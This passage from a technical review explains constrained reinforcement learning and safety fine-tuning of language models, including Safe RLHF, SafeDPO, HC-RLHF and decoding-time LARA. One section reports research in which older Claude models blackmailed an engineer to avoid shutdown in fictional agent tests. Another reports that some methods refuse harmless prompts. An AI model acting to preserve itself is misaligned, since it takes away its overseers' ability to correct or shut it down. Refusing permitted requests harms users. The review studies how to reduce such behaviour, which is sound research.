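where e′ is the speed at which e is changing. The new term acts as friction, and the swings die out. A further term responds to how fast the cost is rising, which lets λ increase before the cost crosses the limit. Engineers call this combination PID control. In a simulated robot task, it damped the oscillation and greatly reduced violations.

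PID control did not end the oscillation. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, found it sensitive to its settings and added a running estimate of the disturbances that affect the cost. They report up to 74% fewer violations and average costs up to 67% lower. Other researchers use a neural network to set a separate multiplier for each state. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this makes the oscillation worse, because the network can penalise safe states near a hazard and lose the penalties it had learned for states that are still dangerous.

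### Constrained Policy Optimization

Achiam and colleagues wanted every policy during training to stay within the cost limit, since a robot can do damage while it is still learning. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward under two conditions: its estimated cost must be within the limit, and its average KL divergence from the current policy must be at most a small number δ. The KL condition matters because the estimates come from runs of the current policy and become unreliable for a very different one. CPO calculates new multipliers at every update instead of adjusting old ones. If no nearby policy meets the cost limit, CPO uses the update only to reduce cost.

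The authors prove that, if each update solves this problem exactly, the new policy's cost is at most

d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes expected future cost. The guarantee is loose, because with δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 it allows the cost to exceed the budget by up to 1,400 times ε.

CPO did much better than that in simulations, holding costs close to the limit. The Lagrangian method usually met the limit in the end but often over- or under-corrected before then. In the circle task, its costs stayed roughly within the limit until the four-legged robot learned to run, after about 350 updates. Costs then rose sharply, faster than λ could adjust.

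Later comparisons favour the simpler Lagrangian methods over CPO. Stooke and colleagues cite tests in Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which Lagrangian methods did as well as CPO or better. Another benchmark, *GUARD* (2023), also found Lagrangian methods the safest overall. CPO kept more of the reward but was less safe on complex robots. CPO applies its limits to estimates, which are probably harder to get right for a robot with many joints.

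### Learning the cost from data

A cost often arrives well after the action that caused it. For example, a robot moving too fast may be certain to crash several steps before it hits anything. Many methods therefore train a safety critic, a network that predicts the future cost from each state. Its training target is the cost of the current step plus its own discounted prediction for the next state. If the only cost is 1 for an unsafe ending and there is no discounting, the critic estimates 1 − V, where V is the safety value from the section on building filters.

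A filter would use this estimate to block an action. Training uses it to measure how much an action raises expected cost compared with the policy's average choice. The software multiplies that amount by λ and subtracts the result from the corresponding figure for reward to get a score, then makes actions with high scores more likely.

Achiam and colleagues used a related learned predictor with CPO. It estimated the chance of entering an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and they added this chance to the cost. The policy therefore incurred cost for approaching unsafe states as well as for entering them. This almost completely made up for the violations that CPO's approximations had caused.

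Someone still has to define the cost, which is difficult if the rule exists only as a sentence. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models* (Lou, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) predicts costs from written rules about what an agent should avoid. GPT-3.5 first condensed each rule. A smaller language model then turned the condensed rule and a text description of the agent's situation into two lists of numbers, each representing the meaning of one text. If the lists were similar enough, the software recorded a cost of 1. The Lagrangian method then used these predicted costs to train the agent.

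The predictions had an F1 score of 93.7% and caught 98.0% of violations. On a map filled with lava except for one winding path, the trained agent broke its rule 3.2 times per episode, compared with 6.8 times when the team left out GPT-3.5. In some tasks, agents trained on predicted costs were safer than agents trained on the true ones. Lou and colleagues suggest that these agents learned from false alarms to avoid actions that were merely risky. Missed violations have the opposite effect, because the policy is not penalised for them in training. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because a program wrote the descriptions from templates and the language models did not have to recognise hazards for themselves.

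### What an average permits

A policy with a cost of 0 in 999 runs and 200 in the thousandth has an average cost of 0.2, which meets the budget in the example. If a cost of 200 stands for a fatal crash, few people would call this policy safe. For this reason, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) rejects average limits for safety-critical systems.

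One alternative is to limit the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst 10%. This average is called conditional value at risk (CVaR). The strictest option is to require every run to stay within the limit. The table applies a limit of 0.2 to the earlier example in each of the three ways.

| The limit applies to | Risky action taken | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| The average over all runs | 20% of the time | 6.80 |
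| The average over the worst 10% of runs | 2% of the time | 6.08 |
| Every run | Never | 6.00 |

If the agent takes the risk 2% of the time, the worst 10% of its runs include all the risky ones. The risky runs make up a fifth of that group, so the group's average cost is 0.2. A tail limit can still allow a sufficiently rare disaster. For example, a cost of 200 once in a million runs adds only 0.002 to the average for the worst 10%.

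*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers et al., 2022) enforces a limit on every run by adding the unspent budget to the state, so the policy can act more cautiously as the budget shrinks. Once the budget is gone, every further step brings a large penalty. With an infinite penalty, any policy with finite expected loss must keep within the budget with probability one, but in practice the penalty has to be finite.

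Sootla and colleagues compared their method, Sauté RL, with CPO and with Lagrangian methods that limit either the average cost or its CVaR. In navigation tasks from Safety Gym, CPO and the Lagrangian method with an average limit lowered the average cost, but single runs still broke the limit regularly. Limiting CVaR came closer to enforcing the limit on every run, but it could still leave a significant number of violations, and it failed on another task, Reacher. With Sauté RL, only a few runs in Safety Gym went over the limit. Most of its runs earned as much reward as the Lagrangian method's, but a few poor ones pulled down the average, apparently because the policy prioritised safety over the task. In a double-pendulum test, CPO and the Lagrangian method met the average limit by favouring the task from some starting positions and safety from others. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that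 Sauté RL does not prevent violations during training. Oh and colleagues require the probability of failure to be exactly zero, and they enforce this with a filter that overrides unsafe actions during and after training.

### How the cost reaches the weights

Without such a filter, the cost affects behaviour only by changing the policy's weights. In its basic form, the Lagrangian update is

new weights = old weights + η · (∇J(π) − λ · ∇J_C(π)).

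The gradient ∇J(π) is the direction of weight change that raises reward fastest, and ∇J_C(π) is the direction that raises cost fastest. Each update therefore moves the weights towards higher reward and away from higher cost, with λ setting the balance. After training, the developer can delete the cost function, the critic and λ, and the ideal policy in the example will still take the risky action only 20% of the time.

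A filter can produce the same behaviour from a policy trained on reward alone. That policy always takes the risky action, and the filter would replace it with the safe action four times out of five. The filtered system would also get a reward of 6.8 at a cost of 0.2, but without the filter the cost would return to 1.

Nothing corrects the trained policy after release, because λ stops adjusting when training ends. Ramirez and colleagues point out that a policy that meets the limit on the training data may exceed it on new data. If the risky action later became twice as harmful, the policy would still take it 20% of the time, so its average cost would rise to 0.4.

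## How is a learned cost used to fine-tune language models?

The harm in a paragraph is harder to count than a robot's collisions. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) therefore trained a model to estimate harm from human judgements, and used its estimates as the cost in the Lagrangian method from the previous section. Several later methods change parts of this design. All the results below come from trained models running without a filter, so they describe the underlying policy.

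### Judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately

In ordinary RLHF, annotators choose which of two answers is better overall. In one of Dai and colleagues' examples, the prompt is "How to become a serial killer". One answer is complete and well organised, and the other refuses and mentions the legal risks. To choose, an annotator must weigh helpfulness against harm. Annotators will weigh these differently, and the label does not record how.

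Dai and colleagues therefore split the task. Annotators first labelled each answer, calling it safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, such as violence, privacy violations and financial crime. They then ranked the answers to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. In the example, the detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness and the refusal ranks higher for harmlessness.

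Annotators agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference. When the researchers spot-checked the labels, they agreed with at least 90% of the separate ones but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. A model trained on the overall preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than that of a model trained with Safe RLHF.

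Even with separate questions, annotators disagreed on about a third of the safety judgements. A cost model trained on these labels inherits that uncertainty.

### The cost model's loss

The reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings alone. Its loss for each pair is

−log σ(r(better answer) − r(worse answer)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss is small when the better answer has a much higher score.

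For the cost model, call the more harmful answer y₁ and the less harmful one y₂, with costs c₁ and c₂. Each answer also has a sign s, which is +1 if annotators labelled it harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The loss is

−log σ(c₁ − c₂) − log σ(s₁ · c₁) − log σ(s₂ · c₂).

The first term is the same pairwise comparison as before. The other two, the sign terms, push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. Suppose the model gives a harmful answer y₁ a cost of 2 and a safe answer y₂ a cost of −1. Adding 5 to both costs leaves the pairwise term unchanged but makes the sum of the sign terms much larger.

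| Costs of y₁ and y₂ | Pairwise term | Sign terms | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −1 | 0.05 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 7 and 4 | 0.05 | 4.02 | 4.07 |

The pairwise term therefore ranks answers but does not set the threshold at which they become harmful, which a limit on average cost needs. Dai and colleagues justify the sign terms by imagining an answer exactly on the border between safe and harmful, with a cost of zero. Each sign term is then another pairwise comparison, between a real answer and the imaginary one.

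On test data, the cost models ordered about 75% of pairs correctly in each of three rounds of training. They classified 96% of answers correctly as safe or harmful in the first round and about 85% in the next two. The ranking adds to what the labels provide, since training was much less effective at making the model harmless when the cost was the output of a plain safety classifier.

### Updating the policy and λ

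Ideally, no answer would ever have a cost above zero. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee this for every possible answer, so Dai and colleagues limit the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ limit.

The limit was 0 in the first round. In the other two it was −3, which required the average answer to be clearly below the border.

Training alternates between two updates. In the first, the model answers a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the answers. The software then adjusts the model's weights with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, to raise

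(r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)) / (1 + λ)

minus a KL penalty for straying from the reference model. Dividing by 1 + λ makes this a weighted average of reward and negative cost. The two count equally when λ is 1, and cost has 90% of the weight when λ is 9. Without the division, a large λ would swamp the KL penalty.

The second update changes λ according to a moving average of recent costs:

log λ_new = log λ + α · λ · (average cost − limit).

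If λ is 1, α is 0.01 and the average cost is 5 above the limit, λ rises to 1.05. The formula updates the logarithm of λ, so λ never reaches zero, but it changes slowly when it is small. At a λ of 0.1, the same excess cost raises it by only 0.0005, a hundredth of the increase at a λ of 1.

### Three rounds from Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3

The team started with a reproduction of Alpaca-7B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 instructions with answers. In each round, the current model wrote three to six answers to every prompt, people labelled them, and the team trained new reward and cost models before updating the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added prompts that exposed weaknesses. The resulting models are Beaver-v1, Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3.

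On the team's evaluation prompts, annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. In human evaluators' comparisons, Beaver-v3 scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. Elo is a rating system from chess, and these gaps correspond to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons.

This is a large change in the underlying policy, but it is less clear how Beaver-v3 would handle new kinds of attack, because part of the evaluation set came from the same attack sessions as the training prompts. Dai and colleagues also tested only single exchanges. They recommend adding checks before and after the model.

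Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better than training on reward minus a fixed multiple of cost, at all seven multiples tested, from 0.01 to 100. Very low multiples sacrificed harmlessness for helpfulness, and very high ones did the reverse. Multiples of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF. Because of the KL penalty, some other fixed multiple could in theory match it.

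### Dropping the reinforcement learning loop

Safe RLHF is expensive, because PPO has to generate new answers throughout training and keep several large models in memory. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a method from 2023, avoids this for ordinary RLHF. It starts from the tilted policy, the ideal result of KL-penalised training:

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Solving for the reward gives

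r(y) = β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z.

Z is impossible to calculate for real answers, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another. Substituting this difference into the reward model's loss gives

−log σ(β · log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) − β · log(π(y₂)/π_ref(y₂))),

where y₁ is now the preferred answer. The developer can train the policy directly on labelled pairs, with no reward model and no new answers. But each pair has only one preference, so plain DPO has no place for a separate cost.

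Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, add one with a method called C-DPO. It keeps the reward and cost models and uses them to relabel existing pairs:

1. The software calculates r − λ · c for both answers in each pair.
2. It draws a new preference for each pair, favouring the answer with the higher score.
3. It trains the policy with DPO on the new preferences.
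4. It measures the average cost of the policy's answers, raises λ if the cost is over the limit or lowers it if the cost is under, and repeats.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B this way and scored five answers to each of 2,000 test prompts.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 1.78 | 10.63 |
| Plain DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 |
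| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 |

With a limit of 0, λ = 0.4 is chosen as the best setting because it earns the highest reward among the models that meet the limit. Beaver-v1's lower reward may be partly due to its starting from an older LLaMA model.

The choice of λ = 0.4 also shows that an average cost below zero doesn't guarantee that individual answers are safe. That model's mean cost was −0.58, but individual costs varied by about 16.7 either side of it. If they follow a bell curve, nearly half of the model's answers have costs above zero, which counts as harmful.

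SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), returns to the original goal of having no harmful answers at all. In theory, it gives every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity. The exponential in the tilted policy is then zero, so the ideal policy never produces an unsafe answer. Any safe answer must also beat any unsafe one, which allows the developer to apply the rule by editing the data:

- If the more helpful answer in a pair is safe, the pair stays as it is.
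- If the more helpful answer is unsafe and the other is safe, the two swap places.
- If both are unsafe, the developer discards the pair.

Ordinary DPO then trains the model on the edited pairs, without a reward model, a cost model or λ. The cost here is only a safe or unsafe label, so the method cannot treat a mildly harmful answer differently from a catastrophic one.

Kim and colleagues also add a margin, which requires a larger gap between the two answers when one is safe and the other is not. *BSO* (2026) criticises the margin as a heuristic that does not follow from the objective. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin leaves the ideal policy unchanged. But a language model gives every token some probability, so it never reaches that policy, and the margin can affect the result. The highest margin they tried, 50, made the model less helpful.

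They tested several methods on the 250 harmless and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

| Training method | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe prompts answered safely |
|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 0% | 14.5% |
| DPO without pairs in which the preferred answer is unsafe | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2% | 84.5% |
| SafeDPO | 12.4% | 100% |

Removing bad examples helped far less than SafeDPO's swaps, which teach the model to prefer the safe answer over the unsafe one. On difficult prompts, SafeDPO was the safest method, but it refused about four times as many harmless ones as Safe RLHF, an older and more complex method. In a separate human evaluation on 100 familiar questions, the two methods were almost equal, with safety scores of 0.943 for SafeDPO and 0.932 for Safe RLHF, and helpfulness scores of 0.499 and 0.497.

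### Limits stricter than an average

A model can meet its cost limit on the training sample by luck and still exceed it in general. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) introduces HC-RLHF, a method that lets the developer set the highest acceptable probability of releasing such a model, for example 10%.

The developer first sets aside some prompts for a final test. Training then uses a deliberately pessimistic limit,

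average cost + K · standard deviation ≤ τ,

where K is larger when the developer wants more confidence or has less data. After training, the software measures the model's costs on the reserved prompts and calculates an upper bound on the true average. If the bound is above the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model.

Suppose the limit is 0, and 100 test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 5. The 90% upper bound is about 0.15, so the model fails. With 1,000 answers and the same average and standard deviation, the bound drops to about −0.3 and the model passes.

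In 30 trials with a small Qwen model, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, this would happen about 4% of the time, so the result supports the guarantee. But every model passed the final test, so the trials do not show how well the test catches models that break the limit. In single runs with a Llama model, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. GPT-4 judged HC-RLHF's answers more harmless than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and less harmless on 29.

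The guarantee covers the average learned cost, not actual harm. It also assumes that users send the same kinds of prompts as in the test, which attackers will not do. HC-RLHF trains its cost model with only the pairwise term of the loss, without the sign terms. As the example with costs of 7 and 4 shows, this loss does not determine where zero lies, so an average below zero need not mean that most answers are safe.

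RAD, a method from *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), uses the whole distribution of costs. It collects answers from the new policy and the reference model, sorts each set from lowest to highest cost, and compares the two sets rank by rank. If the new policy's cost is no higher at any rank, its cost distribution is better in a strong sense called first-order stochastic dominance.

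RAD adds up the improvements over all the ranks where the new policy is better and requires the total to reach a minimum, rather than enforcing this condition directly. Ranks where the new policy is worse do not reduce the total. Suppose every answer from the reference model has a cost of 1, while the new policy's answers have a cost of 0 in 90% of cases and 5 in the rest. The improvements add up to 0.9, which would satisfy a minimum of 0.5, even though the cost of the worst tenth of answers has risen from 1 to 5.

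A developer can prevent this by giving more weight to the highest costs. If only the worst tenth of costs counts, the improvement in the example is zero and the policy fails. Different weights let the method target the mean, CVaR or many other measures of risk, so a medical service could be stricter than a general assistant. In the paper's tests, RAD was more harmless than Safe RLHF and remained competitive in helpfulness. It also did better on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests from outside its training data.

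### A fixed penalty above the limit

Certifiable Safe RLHF, or CS-RLHF, does without an adjustable λ. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximise

average reward − λ · max(average cost − limit, 0),

with λ fixed throughout. The penalty applies only to cost above the limit, which makes it more useful than the fixed penalties in the previous section. In that section's example, with a λ of 5, taking the risky action more often raises the score until average cost reaches the limit of 0.2, and then lowers it. The best policy therefore takes the risk exactly 20% of the time. Any λ above 4 gives the same result, so the developer does not have to find a precise value.

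Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward, because the penalty for a larger violation would outweigh any reward the policy could gain. But in their experiments they chose a moderate λ by trial and did not calculate R, so the word "certifiable" describes the ideal solution of the training problem rather than the models they trained. Like Safe RLHF, the method limits the average cost, not the cost of each answer.

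Human judges compared answers from CS-RLHF and Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts. They found CS-RLHF more harmless on 677 prompts and Safe RLHF on 455, and the rest were ties. For helpfulness, they preferred CS-RLHF on 602 and Safe RLHF on 503. CS-RLHF also uses a different cost model, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

All five successors train the trade-off between reward and cost into the model's weights, while Chittepu and colleagues apply it at decoding time, using the Lagrangian reward augmentation mentioned earlier.

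### When the learned cost is wrong

Pandit and colleagues replaced Safe RLHF's cost model because they found that it reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave a high cost to the answer "You can't realistically pick a lock without a lockpick; call a locksmith or wait." In a test on 1,000 answers from a Safe RLHF model, it marked only 94 as safe. Human reviewers confirmed that at least 714 were safe, so the cost model had wrongly marked more than 600 safe answers as unsafe. Its accuracy was therefore far below the 86% that Dai and colleagues measured for a cost model trained on all three rounds of their data. The two teams used different prompts and definitions of harm, and a cost model may lose much of its accuracy when either changes.

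Pandit and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. With k answers to a prompt, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare but only k safety labels. They argue that the comparisons will outweigh the labels and give some safe answers a cost above zero.

The argument does not seem to hold for the loss that Dai and colleagues published, because that loss also includes a sign term for each answer in a pair. Suppose all the answers to a prompt are safe, and the most harmful of them has a cost c above zero. In each pair, the comparison pushes c up with a strength of at most one half, while the sign term pushes it down with a strength of σ(c), which is more than one half. The loss is therefore lowest when no safe answer has a cost above zero. The false alarms do occur, but they more likely come from the training data or the network's limits than from the form of the loss.

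False alarms mainly make a model too cautious. Missed harm is more dangerous, because training pushes the model towards answers with high reward and low cost. Suppose a reference model refuses a harmful request 30% of the time and otherwise gives one of two kinds of harmful answer. The cost model recognises the common kind but gives the rare kind a cost of zero. Harmful answers have a reward of 1 and refusals a reward of 0. With a λ of 3 and a β of 0.5, the ideal trained policy looks like this.

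| Answer | Learned cost | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 30% | 78% |
| Harmful, recognised | 1 | 69% | 3% |
| Harmful, missed | 0 | 1% | 19% |

Training has reduced the actual rate of harmful answers from 70% to 22%, but the rate measured with the cost model is only 3%. Harmful answers that the cost model misses are 19 times as common as before training. A higher λ would not reduce them, because λ multiplies the cost, which is zero for these answers.

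Safe RLHF collects new answers and labels in every round, which partly remedies the cost model's failure to recognise new kinds of harmful answers. If annotators notice such an answer, the next cost model can learn to recognise it. The final test in HC-RLHF would miss it because the test uses the same cost model as the training.

For the same reason, a language model's score from the cost model it was trained with is weak evidence that the language model is safe. Liu and colleagues' results depend entirely on such scores. Pandit and colleagues tested Safe RLHF and CS-RLHF on 120 jailbreak prompts, and judged the answers with the cost model they had used to train CS-RLHF. By its scores, 98 of the prompts drew unsafe answers from Safe RLHF and 14 did from CS-RLHF.

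Kim and colleagues found that GPT-4, another automated judge, may be biased toward rating safer answers as more helpful. Human judges, by contrast, gave the model with only supervised fine-tuning a helpfulness score of 0.868 and SafeDPO a score of 0.499.

### How far safety training carries over

Training changes the underlying policy and a filter does not, but the changed policy may behave well only on prompts like those in its training. Whether training works at a deeper level than a filter, in a useful sense, depends on how the model acts in situations that the training did not include.

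Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report that models still overfit severely during safety training with DPO, learning their training examples better than the general lesson. They trace this to models learning unevenly from the preferred and rejected answers in each pair.

The most detailed evidence from a frontier developer is Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which studied older Claude models that sometimes misbehaved when acting as agents in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the harmlessness training for Claude 4 had consisted of conversations without tools. The paper concludes that this training did not carry over well to agents, and that they instead behaved according to expectations about AI systems learned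 in pretraining, including from science fiction.

As a first remedy, they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of dilemmas similar to the test, using only transcripts in which the model behaved well. They then tried versions in which the model also explained its ethical reasons. Finally, they trained on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Training data | Size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the test |
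|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 30 million | 3% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with reasons | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as 28 times as much data that closely resembled the test. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. The rate was 19% when the team skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

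The two kinds of training differed more on a separate automated audit, which covered a wider range of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on the audit, while the model trained on advice had the best overall result. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on dilemmas like the test, almost never used blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training.

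Some training on ordinary text also carried over to new situations. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the stories resembled the test. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they are first trained on different documents.

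OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results. It compares a version of a model trained on documents about aligned AIs with one trained on documents about misaligned AIs. The two versions scored about the same on realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. The documents about misaligned AIs did make the model worse in situations close to those they described, but this effect tended to disappear after reasoning training.

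The Anthropic results show that broad improvement is possible with the right data, but they do not show that it is usual. Most of these experiments trained models on written text and did not use a learned cost, so they are only indirect evidence about Safe RLHF and its successors. But a learned cost also acts only on the answers a model gives to its training prompts. If those prompts are all single questions in a chat, as they were for Beaver, a low rate of harmful answers gives little assurance that the model will be safe as an agent.

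Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on a test lowers its measured rate of misbehaviour without making it much safer elsewhere, so developers lose a way of detecting the problem.

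## Can reward and cost be traded off at decoding instead of in training?

Instead of training the trade-off between helpfulness and harm into a model's weights, a developer can leave the model frozen and make the trade-off when choosing among its answers. Chittepu and colleagues do this with Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which scores each answer by

r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y)

and passes the score to an existing decoding method, such as best-of-N. The underlying policy stays the same, so any gain in safety belongs to the filtered system.

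### A search for one number

LARA starts from the same goal as Safe RLHF: maximise average reward, minus the KL penalty, while keeping average cost within a limit. For any fixed λ, the best policy is the tilted policy with r − λc as its score:

π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) · exp((r(y) − λ · c(y))/β) / Z.

The only unknown is λ. Chittepu and colleagues find it by minimising

g(λ) = β · E[log Z] + λ · limit,

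where E averages over prompts. For each prompt, Z is the average of exp((r − λc)/β) over the frozen model's answers, so a sample of those answers is enough to estimate it. The slope of g at any λ is the limit minus the average cost of π_λ. The lowest point of g is therefore where average cost equals the limit, unless the cost is already within the limit at λ = 0.

Average cost never increases as λ rises. Raising λ by a small amount δ multiplies each answer's weight by exp(−δ · c/β), which shifts probability from higher-cost answers to lower-cost ones. Average cost falls at a rate equal to the variance of the cost under π_λ, averaged over prompts and divided by β, and variance is never negative.

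The software can therefore use binary search. It tries the middle of a range of λ values, then discards the lower half if the cost is over the limit and the upper half if it is under. Ten steps narrow the range about a thousandfold. Unlike in Safe RLHF, the developer generates and scores the answers only once, because each new λ just changes the answers' weights.

Suppose a model is equally likely to give answer A, with a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, or answer B, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Let β be 1 and the cost limit 0.

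| λ | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of A | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 1.73 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 62% | 1.62 | 0.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 1.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 27% | 1.27 | −0.46 |

At λ = 0.5, the two answers have equal scores and the policy just meets the limit. A higher λ would reduce reward and make the policy safer than the limit requires.

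A developer can also use the resulting λ for training. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) had already derived the same function for training in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*. They scored a frozen Alpaca-7B's answers to 1,000 prompts, with 128 answers per prompt, and used the scores to calculate λ for eight safety targets. They then fine-tuned the model once for each λ, using DPO on preferences drawn from the combined score. By contrast, C-DPO, described in the previous section, has to retrain the model each time it adjusts λ.

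The frozen model's answers predicted the trained models' safety gains well. This is good evidence that training and decoding can have the same target policy, although Huang and colleagues measured safety with the same cost model that guided the training.

### Why the guarantee covers only whole answers

The limit on average cost holds for π_λ, which assigns probabilities to complete answers. To follow π_λ token by token, a decoder would have to multiply each token's probability by

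the average of exp(score/β) over every way the model might finish the answer.

No decoder can calculate this average for real text. Token-steering methods typically estimate the finished answer's score and take the exponential of that estimate, which can give a very different result. Suppose β is 1 and a token leads to an answer scoring 2 half the time and −2 the other half. The average score is 0, so the usual method gives the token a weight of exp(0), or 1. The correct weight is the average of exp(2) and exp(−2), or 3.76, because the ideal policy would go on to favour the good ending. Chittepu and colleagues therefore call λ a heuristic when it steers individual tokens. They add that these methods make the same approximation without LARA.

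The value of λ is also only an estimate. Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their bound is very loose. Even if rewards, costs and λ never exceed 1 and β is 1, one term of the bound is about 345 with 20 answers per prompt, while the error being bounded, in the slope of g, cannot exceed 4 in this case. Developers therefore have to check the cost of the filtered system directly.

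### How closely best-of-N matches the ideal

Chittepu and colleagues treat best-of-N as a way to implement the constrained solution, but best-of-N can differ greatly from π_λ. In the example, best-of-20 with λ just below 0.5 picks A whenever A is among the candidates, which is almost always, so the average cost is about 1. With λ just above 0.5, it almost always picks B, and the average cost is about −1. It can reach an average cost of 0 only by breaking exact ties at random.

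The jumps happen at different values of λ for different prompts, so the average cost across prompts changes more smoothly, and it never rises with λ. If a higher λ changes the winning answer, the old winner must have the higher cost, since it lost when cost was given more weight. A developer could therefore run the binary search directly on the answers that best-of-N picks, without relying on best-of-N's resemblance to π_λ.

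The two methods differ because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. According to *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026), it multiplies an answer's probability by

N · F^(N−1),

where F is the share of the model's answers that score no higher. The tilted policy multiplies it by exp(score/β)/Z, which depends on how large the differences in score are. Making the best answer ten times better does not change what best-of-N does.

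*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) studies a version that picks one of the N answers at random, with weights of exp(score/β). This is the reweighting from the earlier refusal example. For scores between 0 and 1, its KL gap from the tilted policy is at most

sinh²(1/(2β)) / N.

With 20 sampled answers, the bound is 0.07 when β is 0.5 but 275 when β is 0.1, so a stronger tilt (a smaller β) requires far more samples. Plain best-of-N has no such general guarantee for a fixed N. In an example with three possible answers, where the best had a probability of 5%, best-of-N stayed clearly short of the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence until N reached about 50.

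Other results are more favourable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) draws the N in best-of-N from a Poisson distribution. The resulting KL divergence from the reference model is at most 0.007 above that of a tilted policy with the same average reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) replaced best-of-N with a tilted policy approximated from 8,192 answers per prompt. As the reward model's training data increased, true reward grew in the same pattern as with best-of-N. Neither result concerns a cost limit, which a method can exceed even when its balance of reward and KL divergence is nearly ideal.

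### LARA against fine-tuned models

Chittepu and colleagues tested LARA on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, both fine-tuned on Alpaca instructions. They trained reward and cost models on BeaverTails and calibrated λ with 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts. To be cautious, they repeated the calibration on 10,000 random resamples of this data, which took about two minutes, and used a λ near the top of the resulting range. The table shows best-of-20 results for the Llama model.

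| Cost limit | λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | None works | – |

The filtered system met every cost limit that it could reach, usually with a cost about 0.13 below the limit, perhaps because of the cautious λ or the mismatch between best-of-20 and the tilted policy. Raising λ from 0.61 to 17.37 lowered the cost by only another 0.39. At that point the filter is choosing nearly the lowest-cost answer of the 20, and a limit of −5 would require lower-cost answers than the frozen model usually writes.

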